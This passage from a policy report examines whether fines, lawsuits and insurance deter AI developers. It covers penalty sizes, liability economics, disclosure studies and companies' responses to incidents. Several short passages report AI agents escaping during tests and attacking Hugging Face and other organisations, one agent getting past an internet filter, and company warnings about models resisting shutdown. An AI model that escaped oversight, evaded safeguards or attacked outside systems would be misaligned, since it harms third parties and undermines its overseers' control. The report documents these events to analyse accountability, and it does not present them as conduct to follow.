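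Neither count gives the probability of punishment, because nobody knows how many companies committed crimes. The figures also cover criminal cases, while the known actions against AI developers are mostly civil. Still, they suggest that a large developer is unlikely to be convicted in federal court. The states look like a more serious threat. More than a dozen attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. States can also hire outside law firms, as at least six had done in earlier suits against technology companies (PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*), so a small staff need not limit how many cases an attorney general brings.

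### How large are the penalties?

The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers of general-purpose models. The 3 percent limit applies to companies with more than €500 million in turnover. For practices the Act bans, the maximum is 7 percent or €35 million, whichever is higher. Since 2 December, the banned practices have included selling AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

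American penalties for breaking AI safety laws are much smaller. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California has requested penalties over the Hugging Face attack under its older Unfair Competition Law, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

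The table compares these maximums with revenue. Anthropic's 2025 revenue, $4.59 billion, comes from the prospectus for its planned share sale (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*). OpenAI's figure is unconfirmed. In September 2026, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue (recent sales projected over a year) near $70 billion.

| Maximum penalty | Anthropic, 2025 revenue | OpenAI, unconfirmed $70 billion a year |
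|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models (3%) | $138 million | $2.1 billion |
| AI Act, banned practices (7%) | $321 million | $4.9 billion |
| California frontier law, one violation ($1 million) | 0.02% of revenue | 0.001% of revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, one repeat violation ($3 million) | 0.07% of revenue | 0.004% of revenue |

When a penalty is charged per violation, the total depends on how a court counts violations. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities that California is suing, the penalty would be $400,000, or about three minutes of revenue at the reported rate. If it instead counted a misleading safety claim once for each of a million Californian users, the total would be $5 billion. Both counts are hypothetical, but they show why a company can't calculate its potential penalty from the statute alone.

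California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. That would remove the gain from an offence, as returning the stolen $100 did in the example of the thief. But the agents escaped during research tests, which generated no sales, so a court would have trouble deciding which profits came from the tests. A court order restricting how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more than the penalties if the order delayed a release.

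Private liability has no general maximum and can exceed the fines in the AI Act. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who sued it for copying their books, which is about a third of its 2025 revenue and eleven times the Act's highest fine for general-purpose models on the same revenue. Because copyright law sets damages for each work even if the author can't prove a loss, the settlement is a poor guide to what a jury would award for a death or a cyberattack.

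Whether a penalty deters a company also depends on how much the company gains by releasing a model sooner. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post by the blogger thezvi, cites Bloomberg as reporting that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $5.6 billion a month. If a month's delay cost the company 1 percent of a month's revenue, or $56 million, and the extra testing lowered its chance of a fine by 10 percentage points, the fine would have to exceed $560 million to make the delay worthwhile. The AI Act's maximum fine, which would be $138 million based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue, is well below that. A $1 million penalty would be too small even if testing lowered the chance of it from 100 percent to zero.

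### How quickly do sanctions arrive?

Accusations against AI developers have come quickly. Families sued about eleven weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. California announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th, and sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face. DuPont, by contrast, paid most of what it owed for PFOA more than twenty years after its executives decided to keep polluting.

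Later steps take longer, partly because defendants can contest them. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for information about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's use of ChatGPT. The commissioner says OpenAI did not comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. OpenAI then asked a court to review the order, and the two sides were still arguing about documents eight months after the first request.

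A change of government can add to the delay. British Columbia's government lost power after filing its suit, and the outgoing attorney general, Niki Sharma, publicly urged her successors to continue it, according to HeadTopics' *BC Attorney General Condemns ChatGPT Role in Tumbler Ridge Tragedy*. A company that expects such a change has more reason to wait than to settle.

Slow enforcement reduces the present value of a fixed fine, and it also makes the fine easier to bear for companies that grow as fast as AI developers, because their revenue rises in the meantime. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A $100 million fine would have been 26 percent of its 2024 revenue but is only about 0.3 percent of its revenue for those nine months.

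A fine based on turnover, however, can grow if the decision comes later. The AI Act bases its maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year, which in EU competition law means the year before the decision. If the Commission reads the Act the same way, a decision in 2026 could cost Anthropic at most $138 million. For a decision in 2027, revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would raise the maximum to about $1 billion. This sevenfold increase is far more than any plausible discount rate would remove in a year. It would also be enough to justify the month of testing in the example above. But the Commission can fine a company less than the maximum, and it has not yet shown how it will set these fines.

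### Who finally pays?

OpenAI had some insurance against new AI risks, according to Semafor. Reports of the amount varied, but the highest figure was $300 million, far less than the company might have to pay. Anthropic was paying part of its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. EconoFact explains that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents to predict losses, and that some developers have considered setting aside investors' money instead of relying on insurance. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for it to insure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

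Investors therefore bear most of any large payment at first, and they can afford a lot. According to thezvi, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. In the earlier example of a $5 billion harm, a developer with a 10 percent chance of having to pay needed more than $40 billion for liability to justify the safeguards. Anthropic has well over that amount, and would have enough until the chance fell to about 3 percent. It is not judgment-proof for harms of that size, though thezvi also estimates that it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, which will have to come from the same money as payments to victims. Its $131 billion would cover less than 3 percent of a $5 trillion harm.

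Developers could pass the cost on to customers by raising prices. If usage stayed the same, Anthropic could have recovered the entire $1.5 billion by charging about 4.5 percent more during the first nine months of 2026. In practice, its ability to do so depends on its rivals. A cost that falls on every developer can raise prices across the industry, but if OpenAI alone pays damages and raises its prices, its customers can switch to Anthropic or Google. The cost of a lawsuit against a single company is therefore more likely to fall on its investors, who have some power to demand that it take more care.

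### When does insurance encourage care?

Insurance can weaken a developer's incentive to take care, because the insurer pays for accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can also strengthen the incentive, since it loses money when its customers are careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says insurance has a net regulatory effect if the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh the moral hazard. The insurer might charge careful developers less, make a developer pay the first part of any loss, inspect its testing, or refuse to pay after gross negligence. It might also fund safety research or lobby for stricter regulation.

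The earlier example shows when this happens. A strictly liable developer can halve a 1 percent chance of a $5 billion harm with safeguards costing $20 million a year. We can suppose that insurers charge premiums exactly equal to the losses they expect to pay.

| The developer's position | Yearly saving from safeguards | Installs them for $20 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay $5 billion, no insurance | $25 million | Yes |
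| Full insurance, same premium whatever it does | $0 | No |
| Full insurance, lower premium with safeguards | $25 million | Yes |
| Can pay $5 billion, $300 million of insurance at a fixed premium | $23.5 million | Yes |
| Has only $3 billion, no insurance | $15 million | No |
| Has only $3 billion, compulsory full insurance, lower premium with safeguards | $25 million | Yes |

Insurance can at best preserve the incentive that liability already gives a developer that can pay for the whole harm. It strengthens the incentive for the developer with $3 billion, because the premium reflects the whole harm, including the part the developer could never pay. That developer would not buy full insurance voluntarily, because the premium and safeguards together would cost $45 million a year, while going without both would cost an average of $30 million a year in damages.

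Insurance cover of $300 million barely changes OpenAI's incentive to prevent a $5 billion harm, as the fourth row shows. But the same policy could remove the direct financial incentive to prevent a $200 million claim if the premium did not depend on the company's precautions. Insurers have so little data on AI incidents that they may find it difficult to base premiums on precautions. The available insurance may therefore weaken deterrence most for ordinary lawsuits and barely affect it for catastrophes.

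Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, recommends the reverse, requiring major developers to insure against catastrophic harms but not routine ones. He expects insurers to add the most value when the victims are not customers, because customers hurt by a product can stop buying it, while someone whose computer is hacked may never have bought it. Developers may also be overconfident about disasters that have not happened yet, and an insurer with its own money at risk has reason to be more careful.

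Competing insurers may charge too little to win customers, and some have encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information. Trout prefers one specialised insurer for the whole industry, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Developers would then share the cost of one another's accidents, so each would have a reason to insist that the others take precautions. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that the developer owns and that covers only its risks. Setting aside investors' money has a similar weakness, because no outsider checks the developer's precautions or charges it more for neglecting them.

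Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though it did not fund the research. He accepts that his proposal needs government action. Nobody has tried it with AI developers, so his evidence comes from economic theory and other industries. Without compulsory insurance, investors will bear the cost of a catastrophe up to what the developer can pay, and the victims will bear the rest unless a government compensates them.

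## Are AI developers forward-looking and risk-averse?

How much a company cares about a distant or unlikely sanction depends on its patience and its attitude to risk. Nobody has measured either trait in AI developers, so the evidence has to come from what they do and say. Their conduct usually has more than one explanation, and they often make statements for purposes such as attracting investors or protecting themselves from lawsuits.

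### Long-range spending

Developers plan years ahead when they buy computing power, signing contracts that a company concerned only with this year's results would not sign. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and later agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion under terms running into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's total purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year.

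Another clue is Anthropic's junior debt, which thezvi reports seemed to be trading at around 8.5 percent. If Anthropic's managers discounted the future at that rate, a $100 million fine due in five years would matter to them as much as a fine of about $67 million today, slightly more than it did to the patient company in the earlier example. But the rate reflects what lenders demand, including compensation for the risk of default, so it doesn't show how much an executive facing a launch deadline cares about a lawsuit five years away.

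The same contracts may make Anthropic less patient. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash or even in default. A Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes lists $252 billion in commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft that Anthropic must pay "regardless of actual usage." The payments due within a year slightly exceed its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic has enough cash to afford a slow year, but a long delay to a new model would still leave it paying for computers without the sales it expected.

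All this evidence comes from how companies behave, but it concerns their planning for demand. A company can forecast its sales ten years ahead and still give little thought to whom its models might hurt.

### Risks in company filings

According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its prospectus to risks, while SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long and that Meta's was 15,600 when Meta went public. Anthropic warns investors about models that resist shutdown and agents that take irreversible actions.

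Investors can sue a company that misleads them, so these warnings deserve more trust than a speech. The State of AI makes this point about Anthropic, which for years had gained customers and staff by talking about danger. But the threat of lawsuits also gives a company a reason to list every danger it can think of, because investors who were warned have a weaker case. A long list may therefore show that Anthropic fears shareholder lawsuits. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else.

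In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies disclose AI risks before harm occurs. They collected 9,001 incidents of harm caused by AI systems between 2016 and September 2026 from three public databases, and 18,229 US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the systems. They then used two versions of Anthropic's Claude to sort the incidents and the risk warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. Human coders checked samples and agreed closely with the results.

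The researchers had filings from before and after 1,901 incidents. In half of these cases (950), the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In 845 cases it disclosed the risk both times, in 99 it added the risk afterwards, and in seven it dropped it. The table shows how the share of incidents with no disclosure before or after has changed.

| Kind of incident | Earlier share | Recent share |
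|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 68% (2022) | 26% (first half of 2026) |
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination or toxic content affecting groups or society | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms, such as disinformation and concentration of power | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

In one of the social system harms, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed no risk of that type before or after.

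A company that warns about many risks will anticipate some incidents by luck. Allmendinger and colleagues estimated how many by shuffling the types of risk among each company's incidents in the same year. After shuffling, an average of 54 percent of system failures and 29 percent of social system harms matched an earlier warning. The actual figures were 62 percent and 1 percent. Companies were therefore only a little better than chance at anticipating system failures, and luck cannot explain why they so rarely warned about social system harms before they occurred.

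Securities law requires a company to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so harm to outsiders counts only if it might cost the company money. People who suffer discrimination or lose their privacy can complain or sue, but no particular person has a claim when disinformation damages public debate. Allmendinger and colleagues think this difference explains which harms the filings discuss. If so, companies look ahead mainly to harm that somebody can make them pay for, as deterrence theory predicts.

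The study can't confirm this, because it recorded disclosures, not costs. A company might stay silent about an expensive risk, or foresee a harm and consider it too small to mention. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple before 12 of 72, possibly because a single incident means little to a company of that size. A match between an incident and an earlier disclosure doesn't prove foresight either, since nearly half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to disclose that risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it.

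Companies also seldom updated the risk warnings in their filings after an incident. When they had not disclosed the type of risk beforehand, they added it in only 9 percent of cases. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led to a revision that referred to the technology, product, company or harm involved. This suggests that filings are a poor record of what companies learn, since engineers might fix a fault without telling the lawyers who write them.

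### Warnings of catastrophe

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Yet his company continues to build more capable models. As thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company's core plan is to use its models to develop better ones, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also admits in the prospectus that such models might improve too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

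Someone who accepted a 10 percent chance of death for money would seem to enjoy risk, but Anthropic is comparable only if it could remove the danger by stopping. If the chance of a catastrophe were 20 percent with Anthropic continuing and 22 percent with the field left to less careful rivals, continuing would be the cautious choice. Anthropic presents even its stock market listing as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. However, nobody can check the two percentages, and a company that only wanted profits could give the same justification.

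In September 2026, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). He asked the whole industry to slow down. According to thezvi, Anthropic will let in outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will not slow down alone.

These warnings could prove expensive in court. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Admissions of danger might help such plaintiffs show what the companies knew. This legal risk makes it more likely that Amodei believes what he says, but it doesn't show that the belief changes his company's decisions.

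Anthropic's finances are mixed evidence of its attitude to risk. It has kept most of the money it raised, which looks cautious, but it has also promised to spend almost seven times what it holds. That is a large bet on continued growth, although falling behind for lack of computing power might be an even greater risk.

### Why a cautious company might join a race

Suppose two developers have equally good models. The one that takes the lead will be worth $900 billion and the other $100 billion. Each can test its next model thoroughly or rush it. A developer that rushes while its rival tests is certain to lead. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of leading. Every rushed model carries a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe that would leave both companies worthless.

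Both developers are risk-averse. As in the earlier example, their utility is the square root of their wealth, measured here in billions of dollars. If both test, the average utility is (√900 + √100)/2 = 20. A guaranteed $400 billion would give the same utility. The table shows this equivalent sum for one developer in each situation.

| The developer's choice | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
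| Tests | $400 billion | $81 billion |
| Rushes | $729 billion | $262 billion |

Each developer does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush. Each ends up with the equivalent of $262 billion instead of $400 billion, and the chance of a catastrophe rises from zero to 19 percent. If one of them tested instead, it would cut that chance to 10 percent but would certainly lose the lead.

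A company indifferent to risk would also rush, so rushing doesn't reveal how cautious a developer is. The size of the prize matters more. If the leader would be worth only $144 billion, the same risk-averse developer would test regardless of what its rival did.

Damages after a catastrophe would have no effect in this example, because the developers would already be worthless. A fine for rushing would have to exceed about $406 billion to deter it, far more than any current AI law allows. But a rule requiring both developers to test would leave both better off. A developer can therefore sincerely ask for regulation while refusing to test unless the other does too.

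The example leaves out that a careful developer may win customers who value reliability, and that a lead may not last long. It also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone except the two companies, so the gamble is worse for society than the table suggests.

Anthropic and one of its former researchers have both described a tension between competition and safety work. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, told the Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving, The State of AI reports. Anthropic warned investors that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Both statements come from people with direct knowledge, but neither measures how much testing a developer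 gave up. The reported one-week safety evaluation of GPT-4o comes closer to showing what a developer did, although OpenAI denies that it cut corners.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company will adopt as its models become more dangerous. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of the company's models.

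Anthropic adopted its new policy to avoid falling behind, as Semafor's headline indicates. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has since told investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that its own approach could not fully reduce. The race example supports this reasoning up to a point. A developer so far ahead that it would still lead after testing should test, because a certain $900 billion is better than the equivalent of $729 billion. A developer without that lead should rush. The new policy is therefore consistent with Anthropic being either a cautious company in a race or a company that doesn't mind risk.

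The publication Transformer called the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Under the new condition, the promise applies only when a pause would do Anthropic relatively little harm. If every developer adopted the same condition, at most one would ever have to pause, and in a close race none would. The old pledge was meant for situations in which a company is tempted to continue, so abandoning it under competitive pressure is a reason to doubt other voluntary commitments.

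Anthropic has since made a stronger-sounding promise. On the day of its listing in November, Amodei said the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems for "as long as is necessary" and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He mentioned no exception for a rival's lead. The promise is hard to reconcile with the February policy. Only a decision to delay a valuable model while competitors advance would show which one the company follows.

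Statements to investors may also understate a company's caution. In thezvi's view, Anthropic wants to look as much like a normal company as possible, so it plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in its prospectus. Outsiders can't assume that Anthropic always exaggerates its concern.

### Differences between developers

Ownership might affect how a developer treats risk, though a company can be both publicly traded and founder-controlled. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that SpaceX went public in June 2026 and Anthropic in November. Both had depended on private investors, and their founders still have great power over them. Meta has been public for years, but Mark Zuckerberg controls most of its votes.

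Established companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft have a reason to be careful because an AI disaster could damage their profitable businesses. They can also survive the failure of a model, so they have less need to gamble. But harm that would alarm a small company can look trivial next to their revenue. Alphabet had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 44 percent of its incidents, and Meta before 41 percent of its incidents, according to Allmendinger and colleagues.

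Tesla had done so before 93 percent of its incidents, although its chief executive, Elon Musk, is dominant. Its products probably explain this better than his character does, since most people can see that a crash involving driver-assistance software might lead to a lawsuit. Tesla doesn't sell general-purpose models, but its record is a reason not to assume that a powerful founder makes a company short-sighted.

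Theory suggests that venture-funded laboratories should take more risks. Their investors usually hold stakes in many companies and can lose only what they put in, so one enormous success can make up for several failures. A laboratory with no other business also has to keep making progress to raise more money. This remains an inference. Private developers don't file annual reports with the SEC, so the disclosure study leaves out OpenAI. The databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, but that count may reflect OpenAI's huge number of users and press coverage as much as its attitude to risk.

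Founder control can protect either patient or reckless decisions from shareholder pressure. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control one share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders could not outvote the founders on those matters, whether they wanted faster launches or more testing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the founders' special share carries no economic rights, so it gives them more control without making them bear more of the company's losses.

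The founders do own ordinary shares, and they have agreed not to sell most of them for up to a year, The Tech Portal reports. Many lawsuits take longer than that. Control could also change hands. If fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears, according to IBTimes Australia. If the company looks patient because of its founders, that may change when they leave.

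### Would liability add anything?

Some sceptics accept that developers respond to incentives but think liability would hardly change those incentives. They argue that a model that caused $1 billion in damage would be terrible for Microsoft or Meta even if no court ordered them to pay. On this view, the threat of damages adds little to the fear of losing customers, and compulsory insurance would be a roundabout way of licensing developers.

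The sceptics are right when a developer would lose enough business after a harm to justify safeguards without liability. In the earlier example, $20 million of safeguards halved a 1 percent yearly chance of a $5 billion harm. If the developer would lose $10 billion in business after such a harm, the safeguards save it an average of $50 million a year, so it installs them even without liability. If it would lose only $2 billion, they save it $10 million, so it leaves them out unless it is also liable for the $5 billion in damages, which raises the saving to $35 million. Liability changes the decision only if the developer would lose less than $4 billion in business.

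The sceptics' case is strongest for a catastrophe that would destroy the developer anyway, and much weaker for harm that the public blames on somebody else. Among incidents of fraud, scams and manipulation, 42 percent belonged to a type of risk that the company never disclosed. A user or third party had usually misused the system, and Allmendinger and colleagues note that American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Companies apparently don't regard much of this harm as a risk to themselves, although this evidence comes from their filings, not their safety spending.

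Meta's conduct also suggests that legal pressure can add to the effect of users' objections. Users had been able to object to face recognition on Facebook all along, but Meta shut it down eight months after a court approved the company's $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. The timing doesn't prove that the settlement caused the decision.

Liability can also reveal information. Lawsuits made DuPont's internal documents public, but bad publicity alone doesn't oblige a company to hand over its records. If courts can compel a developer to explain an accident, its customers and rivals may learn what went wrong.

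Liability can also reach developers through the businesses that buy their models. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer about a refund. A company that is liable for its chatbot's mistakes has a reason to pay more for a reliable one, or to make the developer share the cost of those mistakes. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* advises companies to consider shifting risk by contract, for example through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. Companies may have little choice but to do so, because insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026.

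Suppose 1,000 businesses each face a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 million claim because of an AI model's errors. Together they expect to lose $100 million a year. A developer that halved the errors would save them $50 million and could charge them up to that much more in total, if they could tell that the model had improved. If the developer indemnifies its customers, it saves money by reducing errors even when no one can measure them in advance, because it pays for them itself. However, a fully protected customer may stop checking for errors, like the doctor in De Chiara and colleagues' model.

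Anthropic has given some indemnities with no upper limit, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company's contracts also cap liability, but that it has warned investors these caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" when autonomous agents cause harm. The contracts are better evidence than the warning because they commit the company to pay. They show that the developer can bear some of the cost of harm, but not that this has led it to improve a model.

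The indirect route depends on bargaining power. A large bank might be able to demand an indemnity, while a small shop will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. It also requires a customer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so there was no business customer that could have been liable for the damage or demanded better safeguards beforehand.

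## What have AI developers done after lawsuits, fines and incidents?

After most reported AI incidents, outsiders see no change to the product. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,060 incidents that volunteers had recorded in the public repository AIAAIC before December 2024. The table shows how often each kind of response followed, and one incident could lead to several.

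| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 51% |
| Investigation | 34% |
| Lawsuit or other legal action | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11% |
| Fine, prosecution, dismissal or similar consequence | 11% |
| Change to the system's design | 11% |
| Change of law or policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| End of a product or feature | 4% |

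AI companies made public statements in 489 incidents but changed a system's design in only 109. The statements included apologies, denials and excuses.

These shares are rough. The repository depends on news coverage, so it over-represents well-known cases and misses repairs that companies make quietly. Xiao and colleagues classified the responses with GPT-4 Turbo, which was 87 percent accurate when compared with human coders. An error rate of 13 percent matters little for public statements but a great deal for a response that followed only 4 percent of incidents. The totals also don't show whether companies were more likely to redesign a product after being sued.

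*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger collection of 9,705 news articles, of which 6,893 described some response to the harm. The team labelled the responses with GPT-5-mini and checked 300 articles by hand. To cover the responses to real incidents, they added four categories to a list of safety measures that MIT researchers had drawn from published frameworks. One is "Avoidance & Denial", in which a company rejects responsibility instead of fixing anything. The four categories, together with two new subcategories elsewhere in the list, account for about 40 percent of all the labels.

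The study records what journalists reported, whether or not the harm stopped, so despite its title it doesn't test what works. It also counts a lawsuit or a government investigation as a mitigation measure, alongside a company's own repairs. In one of its cases, Air Canada had to refund only about $482 in its chatbot case, yet according to Popchanovska and colleagues it then suspended the chatbot entirely. Because the refund was so small, the airline was probably reacting to the publicity or to the prospect of more claims.

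### Ten changes and what preceded them

The next table lists well-known cases in which a developer changed something. Because it includes only such cases, it can't show how often legal threats work, but the dates help rule out some possible causes of the changes. Reinforcement learning, which appears in two rows, trains a model by rewarding successful results.

| Developer | Trigger and legal threat | What the developer changed | How soon | Other explanations |
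|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Italy blocks ChatGPT, 31 March 2023 | Privacy notices, an opt-out from training and an age check, by 28 April 2023 | 4 weeks | Few, since Italy required the changes |
| Anthropic | Authors sue over pirated books, August 2024 | Had begun moving to bought books in February 2024; agrees to destroy pirated files, September 2025 | First change came 6 months before the suit | Need for more books |
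| Character.AI | Megan Garcia sues over her son's death, October 2024 | Self-harm warnings and tighter filters for minors | Same day | The death itself, publicity |
| Character.AI | More suits; federal inquiry, September 2025 | Ends open-ended chat for minors, announced 29 October 2025 | 12 months after the first suit | News reports, new and proposed laws |
| OpenAI | The Raines sue, 26 August 2025 | Parental controls, 29 September 2025 | 5 weeks | Earlier plans, pressure from state officials |
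| xAI | Regulators act over sexualised images, January 2026 | Limits on Grok's image editing, 9 and 14 January 2026 | Days | Public anger, national blocks |
| OpenAI | Its agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, announced 18 August | About 5 weeks to the announcement | Loss of control, reputation |
| Anthropic | It discloses attacks by Claude on three organisations, 30 July 2026 | Pauses riskier reinforcement learning and halts outside cyber tests, announced 31 August | About a month to the announcement | Loss of control, reputation |
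| OpenAI | An agent gets past an internet filter, 20 September 2026 | Wider pause in work with its most capable models, by 25 September | Up to 5 days | Loss of control, reports about government websites |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra does badly in internal tests; Florida's suit is pending | Shelves the release, 28 September 2026 | Unknown | Safety, customers' needs |

### Character.AI and its younger users

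Character.AI, a startup founded by two former Google engineers, lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, that February. She alleged that Character.AI lacked proper safety measures and did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself.

Character.AI announced its first changes for minors on the day Garcia filed her lawsuit, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. They included more moderation and better detection of conversations about self-harm. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* notes that the company's blog post did not mention the death, although the company linked to the post in a message of condolence. Such features take more than a day to design, so the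 work must have begun before the suit. The managers may have acted because they expected Garcia to sue, or because of the death alone.

Character.AI later built a separate model for teenagers and added a reminder for anyone who had been chatting for an hour, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. In October 2025 it went much further and said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It first limited these conversations to two hours a day. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, confirms that the full restriction took effect on 25 November.

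By the time Character.AI announced its ban on teens talking to its chatbots, it had several reasons to act. A federal judge had refused in May to dismiss most of Garcia's case, and other families had sued. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the FTC was questioning seven companies about their chatbots' effects on children. Journalists had found a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that flirted with a reporter who said she was a child. California had passed laws on chatbot safety, and two senators had proposed federal restrictions the day before the announcement. In explaining the ban, Character.AI mentioned news reports and questions from regulators but not the lawsuits, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

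A defendant might leave a lawsuit out of such a statement even if the lawsuit was the main reason for the change. The change itself would have carried little legal risk, because American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety measure to prove earlier negligence.

In the economic model's terms, Character.AI reduced its activity. SiliconANGLE puts minors at about a tenth of Character.AI's 20 million users, so the company gave up roughly 2 million users. The best-known suits against it also involved minors. Either worry about damages or concern for children would explain the decision.

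The two motives would lead to different decisions about adults. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs, welcomed the restriction but told Fortune that it left in place the design features that make users, including adults, emotionally dependent. Watwe reports in *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that Jain expects the next wave of suits to concern adults. If Character.AI waits to redesign its product for adults until many of them have sued, liability will look like the better explanation.

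Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four others in January 2026. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026) reports that the terms were not immediately available. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The settlement came ten weeks after Character.AI announced its restriction on minors, so only the expectation of paying could have influenced that decision. If the terms stay secret, the settlement will also be of limited use as a warning, because other developers will know that a company can fail to get rid of such a suit but not what settling costs.

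### OpenAI after the Raine lawsuit

OpenAI responded to the Raines' suit within a week. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, promised parental controls within a month and said the company's work on users in distress was already under way. OpenAI released the controls on 29 September, 34 days after the Raines sued.

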